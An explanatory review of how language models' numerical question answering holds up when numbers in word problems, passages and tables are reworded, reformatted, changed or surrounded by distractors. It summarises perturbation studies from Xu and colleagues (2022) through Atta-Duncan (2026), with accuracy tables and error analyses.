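# Numeracy failures in language-model question answering when numbers are reworded, reformatted, replaced or surrounded by noise

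## What counts as a numeracy failure, and what counts as a small change?

Numerical question answering means calculating an answer from numbers given in the question, a passage or a table. For example, if a shop packs 192 pens equally into 4 boxes, how many pens go into each box? The answer is 48. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, rarely miss a question this easy. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave 3,600 short generated problems to five systems built on openly downloadable models, and the systems scored between 96.9% and 99.6%.

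Those scores measure performance on only one wording of each problem. A model that answered the pen problem correctly may get it wrong if someone writes "192" as "one hundred and ninety-two" or adds a remark about the shop's notebooks. Researchers make small, deliberate changes of this kind, called perturbations, to see whether the system still answers correctly.

A numeracy failure is a wrong answer that comes from mishandling the numbers. The clearest evidence for one is a model answering a question correctly and a changed version of it incorrectly, which *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) calls a "flip". If the model gets both versions wrong, the error can't be attributed to the change.

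### Word problems, passages and tables

The pens question is a word problem, a short story that ends with a question, as in a school textbook. Two collections of word problems appear often in this field. *A Diverse Corpus for Evaluating and Developing English Math Word Problem Solvers* (Miao, Liang and Su, 2021) introduced ASDiv, which has 2,305 elementary-school problems, each with an equation, an answer, a problem type and a grade level. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, which has about 8,500 grade-school problems that take 2 to 8 steps to solve. In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. She has 8 dozen cookies, or 96, so each person gets 6. The solver has to know that a dozen is 12, because the problem doesn't say so.

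Miao and colleagues created ASDiv because older collections were repetitive. When they blanked out the names and quantities in MathQA, a set of 37,000 problems, about 85% of the problems exactly matched another in the set. A solver can score well on such a set by reusing the matching problem's equation. ASDiv has no such duplicates. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, counted 24 language-model studies that used ASDiv and 64 that used SVAMP, a harder set derived from it.

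In the passage form, the numbers are in ordinary prose and the system has to find them. The standard collection is *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which has about 96,000 questions on Wikipedia passages. In one passage, a painting sold for $16.3 million, above a high estimate of $12 million, and the question is how many more dollars that was. The answer is 4.3 million. An older reading system called BiDAF found a relevant number but left out the subtraction, answering "$16.3 million".

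When numbers come from a table, a system can do the arithmetic correctly and still get the scale wrong. *TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) contains 16,552 questions drawn from the tables and surrounding text of 182 financial reports. To find how much of a company's 2018 revenue did not come from devices, for example, a system must subtract 5,134 from 110,360. The answer is 105,226 million, but the word "million" appears only in the table's header, so a system that misses it will be wrong by a factor of a million.

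### From the text to the answer

Whatever the form, a solution has two stages, following the diagnostic framework in *Towards Robust Numerical Question Answering* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). In the reading stage, the system detects each number in the text and works out its value. In the selection stage, it picks the operands (the numbers to calculate with) and the operation (what to do with them). For the pens, the system reads 192 and 4, then selects both as operands and division as the operation, dividing the pens by the boxes.

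In an error at the reading stage, the system plans the right calculation but uses the wrong value. It might read "one hundred and ninety-two" as 92 and answer 23 pens per box, or miss the decimal point in "192.0", read it as 1920, and answer 480.

In an error at the selection stage, the system has the right values but plans the wrong calculation. It may multiply and get 768, or divide the boxes by the pens. If the text also mentions 35 notebooks, it may add them to the pens and report 56.75 items per box.

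Once a model has chosen a calculation, something has to carry it out. Many systems of the early 2020s only wrote an equation such as 192 ÷ 4 and left the calculation to an ordinary program. Cobbe and colleagues found that their models frequently miscalculated, and trained them to call a calculator. A present-day chatbot often produces the result itself, so it can read 192 and 4 correctly, choose division, and still write 46. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests the skills separately, asking a model for the expression alone in one test and for the value of a ready-made expression in another. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly sorts wrong answers into errors in logic, number copying and arithmetic. Choosing a calculation and carrying it out are best treated as categories for sorting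 mistakes, since a given model may not do them one after the other.

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, and a long number is often split into several of them. For example, T5, a model that Xu and colleagues tested, receives 768 as the tokens 7 and 68. Models also receive "192", "192.0" and "one hundred and ninety-two" as three different token sequences, although all three express the same quantity.

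The other is that a model can write intermediate reasoning before its final answer, which *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) named chain of thought. For the pens, the model might write that there are 192 pens and 4 boxes, that equal packing means division, and that 192 ÷ 4 is 48. This can greatly improve accuracy. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 20.6% when it wrote out the steps. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, examples with worked steps in the prompt later raised accuracy on GSM8K from 16% to 47%, and the method has since become standard. For the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, the written steps helped mostly with the calculation and much less with setting up the expression. A failure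 rate measured without chain of thought is therefore a poor guide to how the same model performs with it.

### Three ways to change the question

The pens problem can change in three ways. The table shows each, with the value-preserving change in two variants.

| Version | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A shop packs 192 pens equally into 4 boxes. How many pens go into each box? | 48 |
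| Value-preserving change, in words | A shop packs one hundred and ninety-two pens equally into four boxes. How many pens go into each box? | 48 |
| Value-preserving change, with a decimal | A shop packs 192.0 pens equally into 4 boxes. How many pens go into each box? | 48 |
| Value-changing perturbation | A shop packs 236 pens equally into 4 boxes. How many pens go into each box? | 59 |
| Distractor | A shop packs 192 pens equally into 4 boxes. It also sells 35 notebooks. How many pens go into each box? | 48 |

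A value-preserving change alters only how a number is written. A correct system must recover the same quantity from the new form and then proceed as before. For example, the number can be spelled out in words or given a trailing ".0". Han and colleagues turn "$5" into "5 dollars" and "60%" into "60 percent", which leaves the digits unchanged. Atta-Duncan also swaps decimals for fractions, percentages for decimals, ordinary notation for scientific notation (8230 for 8.23 × 10³) and metres for centimetres. Because the new form must have exactly the same value, Atta-Duncan converts only fractions whose decimals terminate, such as three quarters (0.75). A third is excluded because 0.33 only approximates it.

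A value-changing perturbation puts a different number into the same story. A correct system must keep its plan and redo the calculation, and a system that still replies 48 has probably recalled an answer. Each new version also needs a new correct answer. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) automatically replaces the numbers in problems that a model has already solved and recomputes the answers. Some replacements make the problem invalid. For example, 193 pens would give 48.25, but the answer must be a whole number. Replacements can also be ambiguous. If the story has 4 friends packing pens into 4 boxes, a program that changes "4" cannot determine which of the two matters, and Xu and colleagues exclude such cases.

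A distractor is a number or sentence that plays no part in the solution. To answer correctly, a system has to leave the 35 notebooks out of its calculation. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built a test set by adding irrelevant information to grade-school problems.

### Counting the failures

Answer accuracy is the share of questions for which the final value is correct. Equation accuracy is the share for which the system writes the reference equation stored with the problem. The two can differ. If the reference equation is 192 ÷ 4, a system that writes 192 × 0.25 still gets the right answer, while one that writes the reference equation but miscalculates the result as 46 gets only the equation right. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, a program did the calculating, so the only possible mismatch was a right answer from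 a different equation. On 122 unaltered ASDiv problems, T5 wrote the reference equation for 68.03% and reached the right value for 72.95%, a difference of six problems.

Drops in accuracy are also reported in two ways, so it helps to check which one a paper uses. A drop in percentage points is the difference between two scores, and a relative drop is that difference divided by the starting score. Xu and colleagues added a sentence with an unrelated number to ASDiv problems and tested Graph2Tree, a solver built for word problems, on them. Its equation accuracy fell from 66.94% to 13.11%, which is a drop of 53.83 percentage points, or a relative drop of 80.41%.

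Relative drops make it easier to compare a strong model with a weak one. On 100 GSM8K problems in their original wording, the four models in Golsefid (2026), *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, scored from 72% for the small phi4-mini to 98% for o4-mini. Golsefid counts a model as collapsed when it falls below 80% of its own starting score, which is about 58% for phi4-mini and 78% for o4-mini. But relative drops can make a small loss look dramatic. A system that goes from 4% to 2% has lost half its accuracy but only two percentage points.

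An accuracy drop is also a net figure. When Atta-Duncan rewrote decimals as fractions in 1,000 problems, the small model Qwen3.5-4B went from right to wrong on 82 problems and from wrong to right on 10. Its accuracy fell by 7.2 points, although it newly failed 8.2% of the problems.

### Why rewriting a number is the cleanest test

The main advantage of a value-preserving change is that the right answer clearly stays the same. "One hundred and ninety-two" is 192 by definition, so each box holds 48 pens in either version. Golsefid makes the same point about grade-school problems in general, arguing that when an edit preserves a problem's single unambiguous answer, any change in accuracy must come from the model.

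A tester can detect some numeracy failures without knowing the correct answer. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed this idea from software engineering, where a programmer can check a program by making a change that should not affect the output. They call this an invariance test and distinguish it from a directional test, in which the output should change in a predictable way. If a model replies 48 to "192 pens" and 23 to "one hundred and ninety-two pens", at least one reply is wrong. Matching replies don't show that the model is right, since a model that wrongly multiplies both times will reply 768 both times.

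A distractor also leaves the answer at 48, but someone has to judge whether the added material is irrelevant. That is easy for the notebooks but harder for "Another 12 pens lie on the counter", because a reasonable person might pack those pens too. When a perturbation changes the values, the new calculation may be more difficult than the old one, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model depended on the old numbers.

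People also cope well with rewritten numbers, though they answer more slowly. In *The Influence of verbalization on the pattern of cortical activation*, an experiment on mental arithmetic, participants took 1,126 milliseconds to multiply numbers written as words and 863 milliseconds to multiply digits. Their error rates, 4.56% and 4.25%, did not differ significantly. However, *Arithmetic Memory Is Modality Specific* describes a 2004 study by Campbell, Parker and Doetzel in which number words made people both slower and less accurate at simple arithmetic. A model that makes slightly more errors on number words would therefore resemble people, but one that loses a large share of its correct answers would not, at least judging by the multiplication result.

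The human baseline for distractors is less settled. *Word problems*, a review of what makes such problems hard, reports that extra information lowers students' accuracy because they believe they should use every number in the text. *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, however, found no significant difference between problems with and without irrelevant numbers for children in grades 3 to 6. A model that answers incorrectly because of the notebooks may be making a mistake that some schoolchildren also make.

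## What did the first systematic diagnosis find?

Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, examined how much of a word problem a solver needs. Graph2Tree, the best solver they tested, scored 82.2% on ASDiv-A, the arithmetic part of ASDiv, and 88.7% on MAWPS, an older collection. When they deleted the question from each test problem, it still gave the expected answer to 64.4% and 77.7% respectively. A model given no information about word order scored 51.2% and 77.9%, often by relying on a single word. "Every" made it multiply, so when John delivered 3 letters at every house and 24 letters in all, it calculated the number of houses as 3 × 24. To make such shortcuts less useful, Patel and colleagues wrote SVAMP, a set of 1,000 problems, by changing the question, the facts or the order of the text in 100 problems from ASDiv-A.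 Graph2Tree solved only 43.8% of the new problems.

SVAMP showed that solvers were fragile but was less suited to showing which numerical skill they lacked. One problem could combine several changes, and none of the types of change involved writing a number in another form. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021) raised a similar doubt about tests based on passages. Their controlled study of leading systems, *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, concluded that the systems' near-human scores on DROP were a poor measure of progress in reasoning. In 2022, Xu and colleagues set out to test each numerical skill separately, on word problems, passages and tables.

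### Four capabilities and eight perturbations

Xu and colleagues divided each stage of a solution into two capabilities. The reading stage requires number detection, however the numbers are written, and value understanding, which covers decimals and large numbers as well as small whole ones. The selection stage requires operand selection and operation reasoning. They tested each capability with two perturbations.

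| Capability | Perturbation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number detection | Language | Replace the number with its English words | 192 → one hundred and ninety-two |
| Number detection | Type | Attach ".0" to a whole number | 105 → 105.0 |
| Value understanding | Noise | Add a random tenth, from 0.1 to 0.9, to a whole number | $20 → $20.2 |
| Value understanding | Distribution | Add a random whole number, from a normal distribution with mean 1,000 and standard deviation 300 | $16 → $1281 |
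| Operand selection | Verbosity | Insert "(not X)" after the number, with X from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 30 | 6 tickets → 6 (not 30) tickets |
| Operand selection | Extra | Add a sentence with a number from elsewhere in the collection | "Frank had $16" in a problem about John's shirts |
| Operation reasoning | Logic | Rewrite the question so that the same numbers need a different operation | how many emails in the day → how many more in the morning |
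| Operation reasoning | Order | Rearrange the sentences so that the numbers come in a different order but the solution stays the same | 126 DVDs, then 81 → 81 DVDs, then 126 |

Language and Type change how numbers are written but keep their values, Noise and Distribution change the values, and Verbosity and Extra add distractors. Logic and Order keep the numbers the same and change the wording around them. Xu and colleagues made these last two changes to word problems by hand because the stories were too varied for a program to handle.

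Distribution raises most numbers above 500, beyond the small whole numbers in the vocabulary of BERT, a widely used language model. But it draws a separate offset for each number, which can make a subtraction problem nonsensical. In one problem, Frank has $16, buys some toys and has $8 left. The published example changes these amounts to $1281 and $478, which still makes sense. But in almost half of all possible draws, Frank would end up with more money than he started with. Xu and colleagues don't mention this case in the conditions they describe for choosing suitable numbers.

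The rule for Extra is also slightly unclear. In the printed example, the new sentence comes before the question, but the formula in the appendix attaches it to the question itself, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose between the two.

### Systems, data and the Attack setting

Xu and colleagues tested five systems. T5, BART and GPT-2 are general language models that predate today's chatbots. The researchers fine-tuned them, meaning they trained them further on examples of the task. Graph2Tree comes from *Graph-to-Tree Learning for Solving Math Word Problems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020). Zhu and colleagues designed TagOps, which they spell TagOp, for TAT-QA. It marks the relevant table cells and pieces of text, then picks one of ten operators, such as sum or difference, to apply to them.

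For word problems, Xu and colleagues used ASDiv-a, the arithmetic part of ASDiv, with 974 problems for training, 122 for validation and 122 for testing. The language models did much better when a program did the calculation. When Xu and colleagues trained T5 to write the result as well as the equation, it got only 2.46% of the results right.

The researchers also used the numerical questions from DROP (5,283 for testing) and TAT-QA (247 for testing). DROP has no reference equations, so T5 and BART had to produce the answers themselves. A wrong answer on DROP may therefore be a calculation error, which the word-problem setup rules out.

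In the "Attack" setting, a system is trained on the original questions and tested on perturbed ones. In the "Defense" setting, the training questions are perturbed too. Some perturbations don't work on every question. Noise, for example, can only be added to whole numbers, so it can't be applied to a decimal price. Such questions stay in the test set unaltered, so a drop measured over the whole set understates the loss on the questions that did change.

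### Losses in the Attack setting

The table gives each system's original answer accuracy and the change under each perturbation, in percentage points. A dash marks a combination that Xu and colleagues considered inapplicable.

| | T5, ASDiv-a | BART, ASDiv-a | GPT-2, ASDiv-a | Graph2Tree, ASDiv-a | T5, DROP | BART, DROP | TagOps, TAT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 72.95% | 72.95% | 45.08% | 68.58% | 49.42% | 50.36% | 42.41% |
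| Language | −18.85 | −27.05 | −12.30 | −7.38 | −10.62 | −14.73 | −18.62 |
| Type | −11.48 | −15.57 | −10.66 | +1.09 | −7.70 | −11.06 | −5.34 |
| Noise | −36.89 | −21.31 | −9.02 | +0.55 | – | – | – |
| Distribution | −14.75 | −18.03 | −13.11 | −6.56 | – | – | – |
| Verbosity | −44.26 | −29.51 | −11.48 | −33.88 | −9.58 | −13.31 | −1.90 |
| Extra | −27.87 | −45.90 | −28.69 | −54.64 | −11.79 | −11.67 | −1.21 |
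| Logic | −27.87 | −35.25 | −23.77 | −21.86 | – | – | −14.29 |
| Order | −5.74 | −4.10 | −7.38 | −7.10 | – | – | +1.12 |

On word problems, T5's score drops by 18.85 points when numbers are written as words and by 11.48 when ".0" is added, but by 36.89 with random decimals. Insertions such as "(not 30)" cause the largest drop, 44.26 points, or 54 of the 122 problems, even though "not" signals that the number should be ignored.

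The scoring probably explains much of the gap between ".0" and a random decimal. A model that drops the decimal part of 192.0 still gets the correct 48 pens per box, but dropping the decimal part of $20.2 makes its answer wrong. T5's two losses are almost equal (37.70 and 36.89 points) when measured by equation accuracy, which apparently counts a missing ".0" as a mistake.

Averaged across systems, the perturbations aimed at selection lowered accuracy by 19.66 points and those aimed at reading lowered it by 13.15. Xu and colleagues conclude that selection is the more severe challenge. Much of this gap comes from Graph2Tree, though, whose accuracy barely changes under most reading perturbations but collapses when a distractor appears. Without Graph2Tree, the average drops are 17.7 and 15.4 points. The general models T5 and BART start from the same accuracy on word problems, but T5's accuracy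 falls most under Verbosity and BART's under Extra.

Distractors did less harm in passages and tables than in word problems. An extra sentence lowered scores by 27 to 55 points on word problems, about 12 on DROP and only 1.21 on TAT-QA. Training may explain the difference. The average TAT-QA table has more than nine rows and four columns, and most questions need only a few of those cells, so a system trained on these tables gets constant practice at ignoring irrelevant numbers. Short school problems offer much less of that practice.

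By contrast, TagOps lost 18.62 of its 42.41 points when numbers were written as words. This relative drop of 43.90% is the largest that Language caused in any system. Operators such as sum and average use only cells and pieces of text that consist purely of numbers, so they may leave out a cell that contains "five thousand, one hundred and thirty-four" even if TagOps correctly marks it as relevant.

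Xu and colleagues give two figures for how much BART's score on DROP drops when numbers are written as words: 14.73 points in the results table and 13.80 in the abstract. The abstract of the published conference version still has 13.80. The raw scores, which fall from 50.36% to 35.62%, support the figure in the table.

The Logic results fit what Patel and colleagues found when they deleted questions. Asking a new question about the same numbers lowered the four systems' scores on word problems by 22 to 35 points, as one would expect if the systems often chose the operation from the story alone. Rearranging the sentences lowered answer accuracy by only 4 to 7 points.

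### Why changed values hardly affect Graph2Tree

Before Graph2Tree reads a problem, a program replaces each number with a placeholder, so the pens problem becomes "A shop packs N1 pens equally into N2 boxes". Graph2Tree outputs N1 ÷ N2, and the program puts 192 and 4 back to calculate the answer. The text with placeholders and the equation stay the same if the shop has 236 pens, or if 192 is written as 192.0. On word problems, the four perturbations aimed at reading lowered the scores of T5, BART and GPT-2 by an average of 17.42 points and Graph2Tree's by only 3.07.

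The protection isn't complete, since Graph2Tree still loses 7.38 points when numbers are written as words. This is probably because a program with fixed rules finds the numbers. Xu and colleagues point out that such rules often miss some forms, and a missed number gets no placeholder.

Graph2Tree also loses 6.56 points to Distribution, which is harder to explain because a placeholder can replace 1281 as easily as 16. The likely cause is that Graph2Tree keeps information about which numbers are larger. Zhang and colleagues were concerned that a solver with only placeholders would subtract larger numbers from smaller ones, so they added a graph with an arrow from each larger number to each smaller one. Distribution can often reverse these arrows because it adds a separate offset to each number, whereas Noise adds less than 1 to whole numbers and so can't change which of two different numbers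 is larger. A version of GPT-2 with placeholders but no such graph lost nothing to Distribution, which supports this explanation.

Placeholders don't help a solver ignore a distractor. If the pens problem also mentions 35 notebooks, the 35 becomes a third placeholder. Graph2Tree has a second graph that links each number to the nouns, verbs and units that describe it. In principle, this could help it distinguish the pens from the notebooks, but adding a sentence still eliminated most of its correct answers. Xu and colleagues suggest that removing the values makes a system more likely to rely on superficial cues, such as the order in which the numbers appear.

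Part of that loss may come from having more numbers in the problem. In the earlier tests by Patel and colleagues, Graph2Tree solved 93.3% of ASDiv-A problems with two numbers but only 59.0% of those with three. On SVAMP, it solved 78.3% and 25.4%. An added sentence turns a two-number problem into one with at least three, so it would probably lower Graph2Tree's accuracy even if the new number were relevant.

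### Limits of the 2022 results

The test set for word problems has 122 items, so each problem is worth 0.82 percentage points. T5's loss under Order amounts to seven problems. Its starting accuracy of 72.95% has a 95% margin of error of about eight points. The DROP results come from more than 5,000 questions, so chance affects them much less.

Xu and colleagues also repeated some experiments with other training settings. The general trend of strengths and weaknesses held, but individual losses changed a lot. With a learning rate ten times as high, T5's loss of equation accuracy from an extra sentence rose from 25.41 to 40.16 points, while its loss from ".0" fell from 37.70 to 20.49. The extra sentence went from the sixth most damaging perturbation to the most damaging. The table is therefore stronger evidence that these systems are fragile than it is for any ranking of the perturbations.

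The perturbations follow fixed rules, which sometimes produce sentences that few people would write, such as one about "105.0 parents" at a school programme or one giving a fairground price as "6 (not 30) tickets". A failure on such a sentence still reveals a weakness, but it gives little idea of how often that weakness would matter in ordinary use. The rules also apply only to numbers that appear in the text, so they can't be used to test whether a system can interpret "a dozen" as 12.

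The systems were small by current standards. Xu and colleagues trained and tested them on a single machine with four graphics processors, and each experiment took one to three hours on average. Results on SVAMP give some idea of how much models have improved since. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5 gave acceptable answers about 92% of the time on a sample of 100 SVAMP problems, compared with Graph2Tree's 43.8% on the full set.

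Many of the remaining failures reflect SVAMP's own flaws. Nine of those 100 problems made no sense, and o3 correctly solved every standard problem in the study on all five attempts. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) checked 300 SVAMP problems and found 27 badly posed and 3 with a wrong stored answer. In one of the three, the text says there are 14 bags of cookies and the question is how many bags there are, but the stored answer is 2. A high score on SVAMP also doesn't show how a current model handles "one hundred and ninety-two" or "192.0", because the set was never designed to vary how numbers are written.

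## Does the answer change when the same number is written differently?

Whether the answer changes depends on the new form and the model. In recent tests, spelling out a small number makes almost no difference, turning a decimal into a fraction lowers some models' scores by 6 to 9 points, and switching from metres to centimetres makes one model fail three questions in ten. Most of this evidence comes from Atta-Duncan, whose test rewrites the numbers in a problem without changing the quantities or the story.

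### How 3,600 problems become 8,600 prompts

Atta-Duncan's problems come from six templates, which are short stories with gaps for the numbers. A program fills the gaps and works out the answer in exact fractions, so rounding can't give two versions of a problem different answers. It then prints each problem in a standard form and in at least one rewritten form. In one template, a carpenter cuts boards of equal length, and the question asks for their total length in metres. With 11 boards of 3.3 metres, the answer is 36.3 metres. A rewritten version can say "eleven boards" or give each length as 330 centimetres without changing the answer.

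Not every rewriting suits every template, so some problems have more versions than others.

| Template | Problems | Rewritten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Length (the boards) | 1,000 | 1,000 with number words, 300 with converted units, 200 with fractions |
| Fraction of Capacity | 1,000 | 1,000 with percentages, 300 with converted units, 200 with fractions |
| Large-Volume Addition | 1,000 | 1,000 with scientific notation |
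| Combined Volume | 200 | 200 with fractions, 200 with converted units |
| Difference Distance | 200 | 200 with fractions, 200 with converted units |
| Rate Speed | 200 | 200 with fractions |

Each of the five formats has 1,000 rewritten prompts, for a total of 8,600 with the 3,600 standard prompts. Number words, percentages and scientific notation each appear in only one template, so a score for one of these formats may partly reflect that template's story or calculation.

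Some rewritten versions also require extra calculation, even though the quantities are the same. A model only has to read "eleven", but it has to convert 330 centimetres to metres at some point. A drop in accuracy on number words is therefore better evidence of misreading than a drop on converted units.

### All correct, or only all the same?

Atta-Duncan calls the versions of one problem its "orbit" and uses two scores. Orbit correctness is the share of problems for which a model answers every version correctly. Orbit invariance is the share for which it gives the same answer to every version, even if that answer is wrong.

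Suppose a model sees the boards problem with digits, with "eleven" and with centimetres. If it answers 36.3 metres each time, the problem counts towards both correctness and invariance. If it miscounts the boards and answers 33 metres each time, the problem counts towards invariance only. If it answers 36.3 metres twice and 3,630 metres once, the problem counts towards neither.

In practice the two scores are almost the same, because the tested models rarely repeated the same mistake in every version of a problem. Mistral Small 4 did so most often, on 10 of the 3,600 problems, compared with 112 that it got wrong in the standard form. Comparing its answers across versions would therefore reveal most of its errors on this test, at least where a problem has a suitable second version.

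### Scores for five systems

Atta-Duncan tested Qwen3.5 4B, Qwen3.5 9B, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4. The 9B model ran in two versions, with its weights stored in about 4 bits or 8 bits each to save memory. GPT-OSS ran with a low level of reasoning, while the others had their reasoning modes switched off but could still write out some working.

The table shows corrected scores, which include right answers that the original scoring program marked wrong because of their formatting. This often happened with answers in scientific notation. The first two columns of figures are percentages. The others give the change in percentage points from the standard form of the same 1,000 problems.

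| System | Standard form | All versions correct | Number words | Percentages | Fractions | Scientific notation | Converted units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 99.3 | 96.3 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −7.2 | −1.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 99.5 | 94.2 | 0.0 | −1.4 | −6.1 | −9.6 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 99.5 | 93.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −8.0 | −11.3 | +0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 0.0 | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.9 | −2.6 |
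| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9 | 84.8 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −9.3 | 0.0 | −28.1 |

The gap between the first two columns is the share of problems that a model solved in the standard form but failed in at least one other version, since the standard form counts as one of the versions. This happened on 55 problems for GPT-OSS and 435 for Mistral. The gap depends on the mix of formats. For example, only 1,000 of the 3,600 problems have a version with converted units, and Mistral's overall score would be lower if they all did.

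Seven of the 25 changes are statistically significant and larger than 3 points, the threshold Atta-Duncan set in advance for a change that matters. In these seven, Mistral and all three Qwen systems lose points on fractions, the two 9B systems lose points on scientific notation, and Mistral loses points on converted units. GPT-OSS scores highest in the standard form and is also the steadiest model. However, the two 9B systems score slightly higher than the 4B system in the standard form but lower across all versions.

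### Number words, then and now

When the numbers were written as words, the five systems answered between 99.7% and 100% of the problems correctly. In 2022, Xu and colleagues found that the same kind of change lowered the scores of the four word-problem solvers they tested by between 7 and 27 points.

The comparison can't show that current models read every number word reliably. Atta-Duncan spells out only the multipliers from 2 to 12, all single words in English, and only in the boards template. No system in that test had to read "one hundred and ninety-two", which T5 turned into 92 in an example from Xu and colleagues. The two tests also used different problems and different kinds of systems, so the gap between their results doesn't measure progress on a single task.

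Still, the small numbers are probably not the whole explanation, because earlier models could also fail on small number words. In *FERMAT*, Sivakumar and Moosavi (2023) rewrote 1,111 school problems in which about 95% of the numbers had one or two digits. They tested models on 18 number formats, but most of these change the value, for example from 5 to 0.5. Only number words and whole numbers with ".0" or ".00" attached keep it the same. The table shows answer accuracy for two models that they had trained further on generated arithmetic problems.

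| Model | Original | With ".0" | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-large | 28.80% | 29.79% | 8.91% |
| BART-base | 18.63% | 21.24% | 0.90% |

BART lost 95% of its correct answers when the numbers appeared as words, and FLAN-large lost 69%. Attaching ".0" did no harm.

The extra training seems to have caused this pattern. Before it, FLAN-large had the opposite weakness. It solved 11.79% of the original problems, 10.26% with number words and only 4.71% with ".0". The 200,000 training problems contained whole numbers and decimals, all in digits. After training, FLAN-large solved more than twice as many of the original problems and could handle ".0", but it scored slightly lower on number words than before. A large loss from number words can therefore reflect a model's training data, even if the numbers are small.

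Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2025) report a result closer to Atta-Duncan's in *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task*. They gave 49 openly available models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second was true, false or undecidable given the first. Given "John has a total of 16 shirts", the sentence "John has a total of sixteen shirts" is true. If the first sentence says "seventy six shirts", then "16 shirts" is false. Llama-3.1-8B-instruct judged 92.7% of such pairs correctly and Qwen2.5-7B-instruct 93.0%. DeBERTa-v3, the best of the smaller models trained specifically to compare sentences, reached 97.3%. Llemma-7B scored only 49.5% despite being trained on mathematics.

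Matching "16" to "sixteen" is easier than calculating with the number, so Mahendra and colleagues also replaced digits with words in pairs that required arithmetic or comparison. They found no significant difference in scores. But the models were weak at the arithmetic pairs in any format. Llama-3.1-8B-instruct got 57.7% of the main set right. The number words were also fairly simple, since the matching test covered only numbers below 100 and round hundreds and thousands.

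For longer number words, the best evidence comes from *NUMCoT* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which tested seven models on converting 400 whole numbers, some close to a trillion, from words into digits. ChatGPT converted every English number correctly, while Llama2-70B got 62.75% right. In Chinese, which groups large numbers in ten-thousands instead of thousands, ChatGPT got only 61.25% right. The models often gave a digit the wrong magnitude, such as a billion instead of a hundred million, or mishandled zeros.

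Asking for step-by-step reasoning made these conversions less accurate. ChatGPT's English score fell from 100% to 68%, and Llama2-70B's from 62.75% to 21%. Xu, Tan and colleagues suggest that longer responses to a simple task create more chances for error. The test covered only conversion, so even ChatGPT's perfect score doesn't show that it would read the same numbers correctly while solving a problem.

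Number words can also cause errors when they appear in a model's own reasoning. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), a study of small language models, replaced the digits in written reasoning with English words, which lowered accuracy by 2.4% on 335 items. Most of the errors were on items where the reasoning spelled out the final answer, so the difficulty seems to lie in copying that answer rather than in following the earlier steps.

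### Fractions, percentages and scientific notation

Fractions caused more consistent losses than number words in Atta-Duncan's test. When 0.75 litres became 3/4 litres, every system except GPT-OSS lost at least 6 points. The two 9B systems lost 6.1 and 8.0 points, so storing the model more precisely didn't help, although Atta-Duncan didn't test an uncompressed version.

The models also wrote much longer responses when numbers were written as fractions. The typical response from Qwen3.5-4B grew from 113 tokens to 272, and Mistral's grew from 12 to 109. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens for the Qwen systems and Mistral, and 4,096 for GPT-OSS, so some could be cut off before reaching an answer. Cutoffs can explain only a minority of the Qwen failures on fractions. For the 4B model, 82 problems went from right to wrong with fractions, but at most 9 responses hit the limit across all formats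 other than scientific notation. For the 9B systems, 70 and 87 problems went from right to wrong, and at most 26 and 34 responses, respectively, hit the limit.

On scientific notation, the 9B systems lost 9.6 and 11.3 points, mostly because 85 and 110 of their responses hit the length limit. Of the responses that finished, 98.6% and 99.6% were correct. With a higher limit, the models might have solved the remaining problems, or they might have continued without reaching an answer.

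Writing decimals as percentages has little net effect on accuracy in the table, but it changed many of Mistral's individual answers. Of these, 44 went from right to wrong and 42 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Some of these answers may have changed even with the same prompt. When Atta-Duncan reran ten unchanged prompts, one of Mistral's answers changed from 33.79 to 33.7925.

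### How Mistral turned centimetres into metres

Mistral Small 4 solved 98.0% of the relevant problems in their standard form, but 69.9% when the lengths, distances and volumes were given in smaller units. The question still asked for the answer in the larger unit, so the model had to convert.

In the published example, the carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 centimetres each. Mistral correctly multiplied 11 by 330 to get 3630 centimetres, then gave its final answer as "3630 meters". The correct answer is 36.3 metres, so Mistral's answer is 100 times too large. Software that checked only the format would accept it, because it has a number and a permitted unit.

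Of Mistral's 301 wrong answers on converted units, 265 are off by a factor of exactly 10 (96 cases), 100 (70 cases) or 1,000 (99 cases). Atta-Duncan notes that this pattern fits a model that keeps the number of smaller units but labels it with the larger unit, as in the boards example.

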